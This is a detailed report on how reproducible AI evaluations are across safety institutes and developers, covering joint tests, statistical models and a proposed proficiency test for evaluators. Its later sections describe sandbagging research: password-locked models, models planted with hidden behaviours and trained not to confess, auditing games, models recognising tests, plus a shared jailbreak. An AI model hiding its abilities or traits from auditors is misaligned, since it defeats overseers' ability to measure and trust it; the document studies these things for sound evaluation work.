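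This exercise was potentially a better interlaboratory comparison than the pilot, because repeated attempts allow an analyst to separate chance from differences between institutes. On Intercode, ten attempts at each of 79 tasks give 790 results. If the attempts are independent, chance variation between repeats gives the score a standard error of at most 1.8 percentage points, so chance would be unlikely to explain a difference of more than about 5 points between two institutes. Seah and colleagues do not publish the baseline scores by institute, so outsiders cannot make this comparison.

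The variations can still help an evaluator choose settings. Doubling the token limit to 5 million solved almost no additional tasks. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81 per cent of its failed attempts at Cybench, but it mostly used the extra tokens to repeat itself. Model F usually gave up long before the limit. The results became more certain over the first five attempts and changed little after that. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did so on 39.

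### What HiBayES estimated

The analysts used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK institute, to estimate the effects of all the settings together. HiBayES fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which account for levels in the data, here attempts within tasks and tasks within benchmarks. In a Bayesian analysis, the analyst starts with a rough range of plausible values for each effect and narrows it with the data.

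Suppose p is the chance that an agent solves a given task in one attempt. In a typical model of this kind, the effects add up on the log-odds scale:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = benchmark + task + model + temperature + (model × temperature) + token limit + tools + prompt

The log-odds scale keeps p between 0 and 1. An effect of 0.5 raises a 50 per cent chance to 62 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance to about 15 per cent. The term "model × temperature" lets temperature affect the two models differently.

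The analysts assumed that the number of successes in ten attempts follows a beta-binomial distribution. This lets the chance of success vary between attempts at a task under the same settings, whereas an ordinary binomial distribution keeps it fixed. The resulting error bars are wider and usually more realistic. The analysts also used partial pooling for the models' effects, which moves extreme estimates based on little data towards the average.

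The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect, because Cybench was much harder. Model E tended to do better than Model F, though their intervals overlapped slightly. Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect. Temperature was the only setting with a clear effect, and only for one model.

That does not mean evaluators can ignore prompts and tools, because the exercise tested only two variations of each and the error bars were wide. In a separate analysis, one of the new prompts lowered Model F's score on Intercode from 56.5 to 50.8 per cent. The tool test was also mild. When the institutes removed the agent's direct access to Python or Bash, both stayed installed, so an agent without the Python tool could start Python from Bash. Epoch AI had found effects of 11 to 15 points when it tested whole scaffolds, which differ in much more than one tool.

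The effects that Seah and colleagues list for their model do not include the institute. An analyst could add one:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = (the terms above) + institute

This term would correspond to the laboratory effect in the ISO model. Its standard deviation would estimate how much log-odds vary between institutes beyond what the known settings explain. With three institutes the estimate would be very rough, but leaving the term out amounts to assuming that the institute makes no difference. Leaving it out could also distort the other results, because the institutes varied different settings. If the institute that tested high temperatures had a slow server, the server's effect could appear to be an effect of temperature. The common baselines would help separate the two if the analyst knew which institute had run each one.

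### Which model was sensitive to temperature

The detailed analysis contradicts the summary of findings on how temperature affects Models E and F. In the HiBayES results and the temperature chapter, Model E does worse as temperature rises and Model F hardly changes. The report's list of key findings and UK AISI's summary have the two models reversed.

The detailed version is almost certainly right, and whoever wrote the summary probably swapped the labels. On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by about 39 per cent between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the number of different commands it tried more than doubled. For Model F, the software considered at most the 64 likeliest tokens at each step and dropped the least likely of these too. Model E had no such restriction, so a high temperature could lead it to choose much stranger words, which is a plausible cause of the fall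 in its score.

This cause also limits what the finding shows about the models, because they had different sampling settings and Model E might have performed just as well under Model F's restrictions. An evaluator who follows the report's advice to find the best settings for each model should therefore check these restrictions as well as the temperature.

### Faults in the test environment

An agent can also fail because something in its test environment is broken. The analysts searched the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "Timeout" and "Service unavailable" and found signs of a fault in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's.

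The search shows only that a fault appeared in the transcript, so these percentages don't measure the share of failures that faults caused, though they are sometimes read that way. An agent might have encountered a fault and then failed for another reason. The gap between the models is also a reason for some caution, since both faced the same tasks. The models may have tried different approaches, or some of the error messages may have resulted from an agent's own mistakes.

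In a few cases the cause was clear. One task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues blame this mistake for four failures in ten attempts. In another task, both models failed all ten times, and a transcript shows an agent trying to download a file that its environment could not reach, though an analyst opened the same file in an ordinary web browser. Some of the affected tasks could be solved another way, so a more capable model might still have passed them, but the published scores probably understate what these two models could do.

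### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues coded the role of every institute in each of the three exercises, which gave 29 records. They found that the institute had run models in 13 of those records. The table gives their results, with a last column added for comparison.

| Exercise | Ran models | Other recorded work | Separate scores published for the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Singapore, UK, US | Not recorded for the other seven | From three institutes |
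| February 2025 | Australia, Japan, Singapore, UK | Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, US | None |
| July 2025 | Australia, EU, France, Singapore, South Korea, UK | Canada, Japan, Kenya | None |

The number of institutes running models doubled from three to six, but comparisons between them were no longer published. Much of the additional work extended the tests. In July 2025, Korea tried other temperatures and model sizes, and France tried another model and another prompt for the judge. These experiments were worthwhile, but they could not show whether Singapore's main results were right.

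Kenya's role grew the most, although it has no recorded runs. In February it graded and analysed the Kiswahili responses. In July it also wrote ten new fraud tasks with their tools. France was the only other member to contribute new tasks without leading a strand. One of Kenya's tasks was to pose as a telephone company's staff and send a customer a false link for changing a mobile-money PIN. Both agents refused in English and complied in Telugu. The task exposed a weakness that the other tasks might not have revealed, but Singapore ran it, and the scoring followed Singapore's framework.

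Canada also has no recorded model runs, although it is a rich country. It did translation and grading for several languages and helped to analyse the cybersecurity transcripts. Adan and colleagues conclude that the division of labour reflects both national income and how the Network organised the work. They also warn that the reports may omit some activities, and that Canada or Kenya may have preferred these roles.

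An institute that grades another's transcripts can find bad translations and bad verdicts, but it can't tell whether the model would have answered differently on the grading institute's computers or whether the software cut some answers short. Kenya had the best chance of noticing such problems in Kiswahili, where the judges were among the least reliable, but it depended on Singapore to run the model again.

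Even when an institute did run models, several organisations may have done the work under its name. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, names five research groups that contributed expertise. To estimate variation between laboratories, an organiser would need to know what each organisation did.

### What shared software gains and hides

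The Network had good reasons for sharing the work. In the pilot, the institutes spent weeks finding out why their scores differed. For the cybersecurity tests of February 2025, all run by the UK, the members agreed on the prompts beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports that this shortened the review and saved time interpreting the logs. Shared software also makes comparisons between languages fairer. If Singapore runs both the Korean and the French prompts, a difference in scores can't come from two institutes setting different token limits. And a member with little computing power can still contribute its knowledge of a language. The exercises were meant to improve methods, and for that purpose one set of runs in each of ten languages may well have been more useful than ten sets in a single language.

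The disadvantage of shared software is that institutes can agree closely and all be wrong, as hospital laboratories can when they use the same make of instrument. The misnamed Intercode file is a small example, since every institute that used the same task files would have given its agents the wrong file name. The Cybench code and its agents came from the American institute, which was not taking part.

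Shared software also makes the institutes look more alike than they are in their ordinary work. When the British or Korean institute evaluates a model independently, it chooses its own prompts, scaffold and judge. A joint exercise that fixes all of these can test whether the institutes follow instructions consistently, but not how much their independent results would differ. Chemists make the same distinction between collaborative studies, in which every laboratory follows one prescribed method, and proficiency tests, in which laboratories usually use their own routine methods.

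An exercise could have most of the benefits of both approaches if one institute ran the whole test and a second independently repeated part of it. The February exercise nearly did this. Suppose Singapore's and Japan's runs of the 699 Japanese prompts gave different verdicts on 70 of them, with 35 responses acceptable only in Singapore's run and 35 only in Japan's. By the formula used for the pilot, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be about 1.2 percentage points, so the comparison would usually detect a real difference of 3 points. The reruns already exist, and if the same judge or graders scored both runs, Singapore and Japan would only need to publish four numbers for each model: how many responses were acceptable in both runs, in neither, only in Singapore's and only in Japan's.

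## Several organisations testing the same closed model, 2024 to 2026

Most of the models that governments worry about are closed, so their developers decide who may test them, when, and in which version. Since 2024 several organisations have tested the same closed models, but they have seldom used the same tests.

### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

In late 2024 the American and British institutes, then both called AI Safety Institutes (AISI), tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) describe the work on Claude as a joint evaluation, but each institute ran its own tests. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a more exact description, "separate but complementary tests".

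| Subject | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | LAB-Bench, multiple-choice questions about laboratory research | Results not published |
| Cybersecurity | Cybench, 40 public tasks | 47 tasks, 32 of them private |
| Software and AI development | MLAgentBench, nine tasks in improving machine-learning models | 14 groups of tasks, just over half adapted from METR's |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests | HarmBench and three other sets |

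The institutes' methods were otherwise similar. Both ran the model in a simple scaffold, normally at temperature 1, and gave it ten attempts on most cybersecurity tasks. The UK institute could probably have run Cybench without much extra work.

The two institutes' tests overlapped only on HarmBench, where both took requests from the same three categories. The UK institute gave the American team one of its jailbreaks, so both tried the same attack on the same model. The British judge, an AI model, marked each response as compliant or not, and Claude complied in 77.8 per cent of single attempts. The American judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 5, and at least half of the responses to each of the four attacks the Americans tried scored 4 or 5.

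To compare these results, an analyst would have to decide which American scores count as compliance. A score of 2, for example, means a mostly unhelpful response with one useful detail, and the British judge might have put such a response in either group. The American result is compatible with the British figure, but it would also be compatible with a figure of 55 or 95 per cent.

The judges had different weaknesses too. American staff graded 50 responses by hand and adjusted their judge until it agreed with them reasonably well. It matched their score on 32 of the 50 and was within one point on 47, but agreement on new responses may be lower because they tuned it on these 50. For each combination of model, dataset and attack, British staff checked at least 80 responses that their judge had marked as compliant. They agreed with it more than 90 per cent of the time for the shared attack. This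 check could find responses wrongly marked as compliant, but not compliant responses that the judge had missed.

If the institutes kept the responses, they could still have each judge grade both sets, which would show how much of any difference came from the grading.

### A repeat by the same institute

The American institute ran Cybench again in December, when it tested o1, and included the older models for reference. The reports on Claude and on o1 (US AISI and UK AISI (2024)) therefore contain a repeat test. The table gives the average percentage of attempts that succeeded.

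| Model | November 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October version) | 26.5 | 29.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June version) | 25.3 | 26.2 |
| o1-preview | 25.8 | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o | 19.0 | 21.0 |

The published standard errors are between 5 and 7 points, which makes these changes look trivial. But those errors mostly reflect the choice of tasks, and the tasks were the same both times. If p is the share of the ten attempts at a task that succeeded, the standard error from repeating the test on the same 40 tasks is

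√(Σ p(1 − p) ÷ 10) ÷ 40

The standard error for the October version of Claude, calculated from the November results, is 0.8 percentage points. If the December figure was similar, the difference between the two runs has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and the observed rise of 3.3 points is three times that.

So chance alone probably does not explain the change. On one task, "back-to-the-past", success rose for all four models, including from 40 to 100 per cent for the June version of Claude. The institute had adapted its agents because the early version of o1 had trouble using tools, and this may have helped the other models as well. The institute also seems to have used the October version of Claude through Anthropic in November and through Amazon in December. That change of provider could not explain a rise for OpenAI's models, so a change to the agent or the task seems more likely.

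The British institute also repeated its cybersecurity tests on the October version of Claude. Claude's success rate on the easier tasks, counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, was 90 per cent both times. On the harder "apprentice" tasks it rose from 36 to 46 per cent, but this was a difference of only one solved task, from five out of 14 to six out of 13.

### Two institutes, opposite rankings

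In the December tests, the American testers found o1 better than Claude at cybersecurity, while the British testers found it worse. In the cybersecurity figures below, a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeded. The software figures are averages over single attempts.

| Test | Institute | o1 (%) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | US | 45 | 35 |
| Cybersecurity, easier tasks | UK | 79 | 90 |
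| Cybersecurity, apprentice tasks | UK | 36 | 46 |
| Software engineering | UK | 50 | 67 |

(The British summary gives o1's score on the apprentice tasks as 46 per cent, but the detailed results give 36.)

None of the differences in cybersecurity is large for so few tasks, and the British institute considered the difference it found within the margin of error. If the reversal is real, the tests might explain it, because Cybench has 15 cryptography tasks and the three tasks that only o1 solved were all in cryptography. The agents might also explain it, since o1 needed help with tools and one institute may have provided better help than the other. Each institute used only its own tests, so the results cannot show which explanation is right.

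### The exchange between Anthropic and OpenAI

In summer 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards to keep them from interrupting the tests. OpenAI usually left Claude's reasoning on, and it omitted tests that used a type of instruction the two companies handle differently.

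In a hypothetical example, OpenAI's tests find that a model misbehaves in 5 per cent of cases, and Anthropic's find 15 per cent.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI runs them | 5% | Not done |
| Anthropic runs them | Not done | 15% |

Anthropic's tests may be harder, or Anthropic may be better at provoking misbehaviour or stricter in grading it. In the simplest model,

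result = general level + evaluator effect + test effect

and the gap of 10 points is the difference between the evaluators plus the difference between the tests. Many combinations add up to 10.

The two missing results, from each company running the other's tests, would show whether the gap comes from the tests or the evaluators. If OpenAI also found 15 per cent with Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic found 5 per cent with OpenAI's, the whole gap would come from the tests. If OpenAI found 5 per cent with both sets and Anthropic found 15 per cent with both, it would come from the evaluators. Testing more models does not help while each company uses only its own tests. The American and British results on o1 are missing the same two combinations of evaluator and tests.

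With all four cells, an analyst could also see whether each company gets unusual results with its own tests, perhaps because its staff know how to run them. The analyst would need repeated runs, because chance could produce a similar pattern.

The exchange was still useful for other purposes. OpenAI found that its reasoning models, such as o3, generally did best in both companies' tests. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) also reports that o3 was the most robust of the OpenAI models, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. When different evaluators using different tests reach the same conclusion, that conclusion is unlikely to be due entirely to one test or one evaluator, though disagreement is much harder to interpret.

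Comparisons between the companies' models are weaker, even within one set of tests. In one OpenAI test, users try to talk a model out of its original instructions. OpenAI's testers found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI then replayed them to the others. Claude did slightly better than o3, but OpenAI expected this because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses. Claude may have other weaknesses that nobody had looked for. In a jailbreaking test, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for errors by its automatic grader.

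OpenAI did not aim for an exact comparison, and said that differences in access and familiarity made a fair one difficult. It thought more standardised scaffolding would make future exchanges easier. A smaller change would be for each company to run one of the other's tests as well as its own.

### When a developer and an outsider measure the same thing

The best numerical comparison for a closed model comes from a side experiment on the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose GPQA Diamond scores from Anthropic and Epoch AI differed by 10 points. UK AISI also gave the model GPQA questions, to check whether UK AISI's main jailbreak made it less capable. US AISI and UK AISI report scores of 60.6 per cent without the jailbreak and 60.1 per cent with it. These match 120 and 119 correct answers out of 198, the size of the Diamond set, so UK AISI probably used that set.

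Anthropic, the British institute and Epoch AI therefore seem to have got 65, 61 and 55 per cent from the same model on the same questions. No scaffold was necessary, so the gaps probably come from settings, scoring and chance. If the British figure comes from one run, its standard error from chance variation between repeats is at most 3.5 points. The British figure could easily be consistent with either of the other two, so it does not show which is more typical.

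The clearest pair of results for 2025 is OpenAI's and SecureBio's virology scores for o3, which were 59 and 44 per cent. The two tests used different answer formats and some different questions, so the gap is poor evidence of how the evaluators differ.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August 2026 that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators.

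Anthropic and METR largely agree on the number but disagree about how to describe it. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Their agreement is weak evidence that the number is right, because METR made its calculation from Anthropic's figures instead of repeating the measurements.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on much wider access to the company. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was missing, but outsiders who see only the published version cannot attempt their own estimate. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second evaluator with the same access might have reached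 a different estimate.

### Why repeating a test on a closed model is difficult

The first difficulty is ensuring that every organisation tests the same model. US AISI and UK AISI tested an early version of o1 that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release and had trouble with tools and formatting. They warned that a version better suited to tools might score higher. An evaluator who tested the released model would therefore have tested a slightly different system. Dated version names make an unnoticed change between two tests less likely, but still possible.

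Safeguards complicate this further. A model may refuse a dangerous question because of its training, or a separate filter may block the answer. An evaluator can measure what the model knows with the filter off, or what a user could get with it on. METR (2026) had access to both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently with fewer restrictions, for its test. Two evaluators would have to agree on which version to use, and report it.

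OpenAI also gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding software, as a scaffold. If every evaluator followed the guide, their scores would probably agree better, but they would all depend on the developer's idea of a good set-up. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete about half the time. It found that, even with the scaffold fixed, the result depended heavily on METR's choices in analysing the data, so a second team might get a different time horizon from the same transcripts.

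The secrecy of test items is another obstacle. Evaluators keep items private so that developers do not train on the answers, and because some items could help an attacker. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, therefore puts detailed evaluation methods in a "gray area". She advises the British and American institutes not to share results with the wider Network by default before a model is released, because leaks could damage developers' trust. But she also warns that avoiding all duplication may lead to a research "monoculture", and recommends that several institutes scrutinise some results and methods.

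A trusted partner can repeat a test even when its tasks are kept secret. The British institute's software tests included tasks from METR's private collection, so METR had already shared secret tasks with a government evaluator. The two organisations could have compared their scores on those tasks for a closed model that both could test.

Cost limits how often anyone can repeat a test. One model's run on Cybench took 400 attempts of up to 100 messages each. The American institute let o1 try each of 33 biology questions 20 times, but decided against doing the same for a set of 600 because of the cost. UK AISI has since released optstop, a tool that repeats an evaluation only where the estimate is still uncertain. This should make repeats cheaper, but two evaluators using such a tool should agree on the stopping rule beforehand.

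The developer can also refuse access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026. The institute had worked with the company on earlier models. A comparison that needs two outside evaluators to have early access can fail if the developer turns either away.

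Developers can also affect what outsiders publish. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. If a developer can hold back a result that disagrees with its own, the published results will agree more closely than the full set of results does. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this to METR, but readers of a comparison would need assurance that nobody could remove a result after seeing it, which the rules for key comparisons provide.

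### The access agreements of late 2026

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. The team's six members have company equipment, a workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), METR publishes its own findings, and Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto a report. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

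OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These agreements let evaluators see much more than they could through a public service, including evidence about how a company uses its models internally. None of the announced terms appears to require two evaluators to run the same test on the same model. Giving evaluators separate scopes may even make such duplication less likely. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter in addition to access.

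METR now works inside both companies, and it had already tried a version of this arrangement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. A single evaluator can apply similar standards to several developers, which makes comparisons between them fairer. But if METR is consistently too strict or too lenient, its results for all four will be wrong in the same direction.

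OpenAI's four assessors would make the opposite design possible, in which several evaluators test one model. Two of them could test the same stored version with the same items and budget, each using its own scaffold and submitting its results before seeing the other's. Two results would give only a very rough idea of how much evaluators differ in general, but they could expose a large error that neither team would have found alone.

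Developers' written policies give little reason to expect them to have several organisations test the same model unless prompted. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. Third-party replication was not scored separately, but commitments to independent oversight in general were rare, and seven of the companies scored zero for internal audit. For risk analysis and evaluation, a company that combined the best commitments of all 12 would have scored only 39 per cent. The scores cover written commitments, and under the 2026 agreements some companies now allow outsiders more access than those commitments required.

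## What a proficiency test for AI evaluators would look like

A company that wants an AI system tested has few ways to tell a good evaluator from a bad one. Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, complains in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients can read an evaluator's staff profiles but can't find out whether those people have done such work before. He would start by building accreditation, in which an outside body vouches for an evaluator's competence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who audits the auditors under the White House's AI accord. Both run firms that sell assurance, so they might gain from accreditation. But an accreditor needs a way to check whether an evaluator gets the right answers, and other fields usually use a proficiency test.

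### Guidance and accreditation proposals, 2025 and 2026

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. In a post titled *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the British institute AISI says it hopes agreed practices will make evaluations easier to compare. The guidance covers existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, attempts to get past a model's safeguards, studies of whether AI helps people with harmful tasks, and the interpretation of results. These exclusions include nearly everything the Network's members tested together in 2025.

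The guidance does not include an interlaboratory comparison. The closest thing to one is a check against published scores, in which evaluators should try their set-up on a small exploratory set of items, see whether the results are broadly consistent with the developer's or other published figures, and investigate large discrepancies. The Network suggests starting with only two to five items, which is far too few. Suppose the published score is 80 per cent and a fault in the set-up has cut it to 60. The model would still get at least three of five questions right about two-thirds of the time, and even three would not be unusual for a model that scores 80 per cent.

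A larger set would make the check more sensitive, but it would still bias evaluators towards the developer's figure. The three institutes ran the same risk when they debugged Singapore's low score in 2024.

NIST's draft AI 800-2 describes practices for automated benchmark evaluations, covering how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. NIST's public summary of the draft does not mention comparisons between evaluators. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urges NIST to make a model's reliability an objective in its own right. That would encourage evaluators to repeat their own runs, but not to have other evaluators repeat them.

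The Network points out that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate reproducibility as well as validity. Rerunning the same code can demonstrate reproducibility in the machine-learning sense, but demonstrating it in the measurement sense requires a second evaluator.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. According to a summary by Adan and colleagues, evaluators need enough access, computing power and time, and must control their methods and how their findings are presented. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's rules on conflicts of interest are too weak. On the checklist, evaluators state whether their staff simultaneously work for the developer or its direct competitors. METR answered "No" in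 its autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts interests from the previous 48 months.

Stricter rules would deal with that problem, but they would not show whether an evaluator measures correctly. An evaluator with no ties to anyone can still cut off a model's answers by mistake. A proficiency test would not catch a skilled evaluator who softens a report to protect future access.

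The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) is the proposal with the most obvious place for a proficiency test. It recommends a clearinghouse under direct government oversight, formal accreditation with minimum benchmarks for auditors, an industry fee to fund them, and neutral assignment of auditors to audits. None of these recommendations is specifically for a proficiency test, but the accreditation benchmarks could include one, just as American hospital laboratories must enrol in a proficiency testing scheme to be allowed to test patients' samples. The clearinghouse could also use the results when assigning auditors.

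### Building a right answer into a model

Researchers have found two ways to give a model a known property, just as a chemist can add a known amount of copper to a feed.

One is to hide an ability by password-locking, which means training a model to do badly on a task unless the prompt contains a secret password. The organiser can use the password to measure what the model can do, while participants have to find out without it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied sandbagging, which means concealing one's abilities during a test. It required a password-locked model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, by a statistically significant margin on 100 questions. The password could not contain any hint about how to do the task. The score with the password can therefore serve as an assigned value.

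The other way is to plant a trait. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring one country. They trained some models on conversations that showed the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it, then trained all of them not to confess. They tested each model in 50 scenarios to confirm that it had the behaviour. The assigned value is a description, so an organiser would have to decide how closely a participant's answer must match it. Sheshadri and colleagues let an AI investigator make ten guesses about each model and counted a success if any was right. A proficiency test should probably allow fewer guesses and penalise wrong ones.

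A planted trait may be easier or harder to find than one that arises by accident, a drawback similar to that of freeze-dried serum in hospital tests. In AuditBench, the investigator's best tool succeeded on more than 80 per cent of attempts with models trained on documents. With models trained on conversations, it brought only modest gains over ordinary chatting, and these largely disappeared when the models were trained harder not to confess. Tools that examine the model's internals helped with some of the document-trained models and hardly at all with the others. An organiser who used only one training method could therefore produce a ranking that poorly reflects how well evaluators work on real models. Using several methods, as AuditBench does, is the best available remedy, but it doesn't settle the objection, because nobody has a stock of naturally deceptive models to compare with the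 artificial ones. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models in particular may reveal their abilities more easily than a model that underperforms because of its own goals.

Planted models also partly address the worry that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. If every evaluator uses similar prompts and the model recognises them all, the evaluators will agree on a misleading score. An organiser can train a model to underperform only when a prompt looks like an exam question, and see which evaluators notice. Since the organiser chose the trigger, this can't show how often ordinary models recognise tests, and the Network warns that a model may do so without giving any sign of it in its answers.

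### Two auditing games

The closest existing equivalent to a proficiency test for evaluators is an auditing game that Samuel Marks of Anthropic and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and gave it to four teams without telling them the objective. As in a proficiency test, every team examined the same item and the organisers knew the answer. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective. Those three could study the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

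The game suggests that access matters a great deal, but only one team was restricted to prompts, and its failure could also be due to its skill or luck. Three successes out of four is too small a sample to tell us much about evaluators in general. The teams also had only one model to examine, and since that model did have a problem, a team that suspects every model would have done well.

The British institute's game in late 2025, run with the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, corrected that fault but had only one team of investigators. Taylor and colleagues report that a red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging. The other three were decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, that might look suspicious but did not lower their scores. A blue team of similar size had to identify the sandbagging models and the tasks on which they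 sandbagged. A referee enforced the rules. To win outright, the blue team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90 per cent or more for each sandbagging model and 50 per cent or less for each decoy, with evidence that the referee found clear enough.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity, but could not train the models. It classified only one of the five correctly, missing one sandbagger and mistaking all three decoys for sandbaggers. In a second phase of 80 person-hours, it could also train the models on a few correct answers. This exposed the sandbagger it had missed and raised its score to two out of five, the same score it would have got by calling every model a sandbagger.

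Training on a single worked answer was enough to restore the sandbagging models' full performance, but it sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so improvement alone doesn't show that a model was sandbagging. This matters to an evaluator who has to report whether a model was hiding something, though it may not matter to one who only wants to know what the model can do.

A team that tossed a coin for each model would get at most one of five right about 19 per cent of the time, so even the first result is weak evidence about this team's ability. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that one blue team and ten models, including five from a practice game, cannot give reliable detection rates. Their rules would still suit a proficiency test with few changes, because they set the pass criteria, time limits and penalties for false alarms before anyone saw the models.

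### An illustrative exercise

The design below combines these ideas with methods from measurement laboratories. Its numbers are illustrative, and an organiser would want to run a small trial before settling on them.

| Feature | Illustrative choice |
|---|---|
| Participants | Nine evaluators |
| Models | Three open-weight models: one ordinary, one with a hidden ability, one decoy |
| Tests | 500 new questions with short answers, and 60 new agent tasks |
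| Repeats | Three runs of the questions and ten attempts at each agent task, for each model |
| Fixed arm | Everyone follows the same written protocol |
| Free arm | Everyone chooses their own prompts, scaffold and settings, within 160 person-hours |
| Time | Eight weeks to prepare, two weeks to run the tests and report |

In the fixed arm, the organiser specifies the prompts, the temperature, the token limits, the agents' tools and the marking rules. Each evaluator writes or adapts its own software to run the test to this specification. If everyone followed the instructions perfectly, the scores would differ only by chance, so any further spread comes from faults in execution, such as a program that misreads answers or a server that degrades the model. Supplying finished code would take less work, but it would hide such faults or give every evaluator the same ones.

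In the free arm, evaluators use the same models and items but try to find the most each model can do. The spread in results also reflects their skill and judgement.

At the start, the organiser sends out the models, the protocol and a tuning set of 300 questions and 40 agent tasks, all separate from the scored items. After eight weeks, each evaluator sends back a fingerprint of its software for both arms, which is a short code that would change if anyone altered the files. The organiser releases the scored items only after receiving the fingerprint, which makes it much harder to tune on them. The tuning share is smaller than the Network's rule of thumb, but the Network also says the number of tuning items usually matters more than the percentage.

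By the deadline, every evaluator submits its scores, its uncertainty budget and all its transcripts. Evaluators must not discuss their results with each other before then. For the free arm, each evaluator also estimates the highest score a competent team could have reached with the same time and budget, and the probability that each model is hiding an ability. The organiser doesn't reveal how many models are hiding abilities, and in some rounds the number should be zero.

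The models need careful disguise because an evaluator who holds the weights could recognise a public model, subtract its weights from the altered ones, and study what the organiser changed. Retraining all three models slightly would remove the easiest clue, which is an exact match between one file and the public version. Alternatively, the organiser could run the models and let evaluators send prompts. This would be more like testing a closed model, but the fixed arm could then not reveal faults in the evaluators' own servers.

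The number of repeats needed depends on how much scores vary by chance. Suppose that p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of getting an item right, averages 0.08 for the questions and 0.12 for the agent tasks. The standard deviation of a single run is then about 1.3 percentage points on 500 questions and 4.5 points on 60 agent tasks. Averaging three runs of the questions reduces it to 0.7 points, and averaging ten attempts at each agent task reduces it to 1.4 points.

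The statistical model can build on NIST's guidance of February 2026, AI 800-3. NIST separates the variation in a model's results into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. An organiser with results from several evaluators can add terms for them:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = model + question + evaluator + (evaluator × model)

The evaluator term is the laboratory effect, and the evaluator × model term captures cases where an evaluator does unusually well with one model, for example by unlocking its hidden ability. The analyst fits the formula separately to each test and each arm. NIST also uses statistical models like this one to find suspicious questions, and the organiser could check those questions before looking at any evaluator's score.

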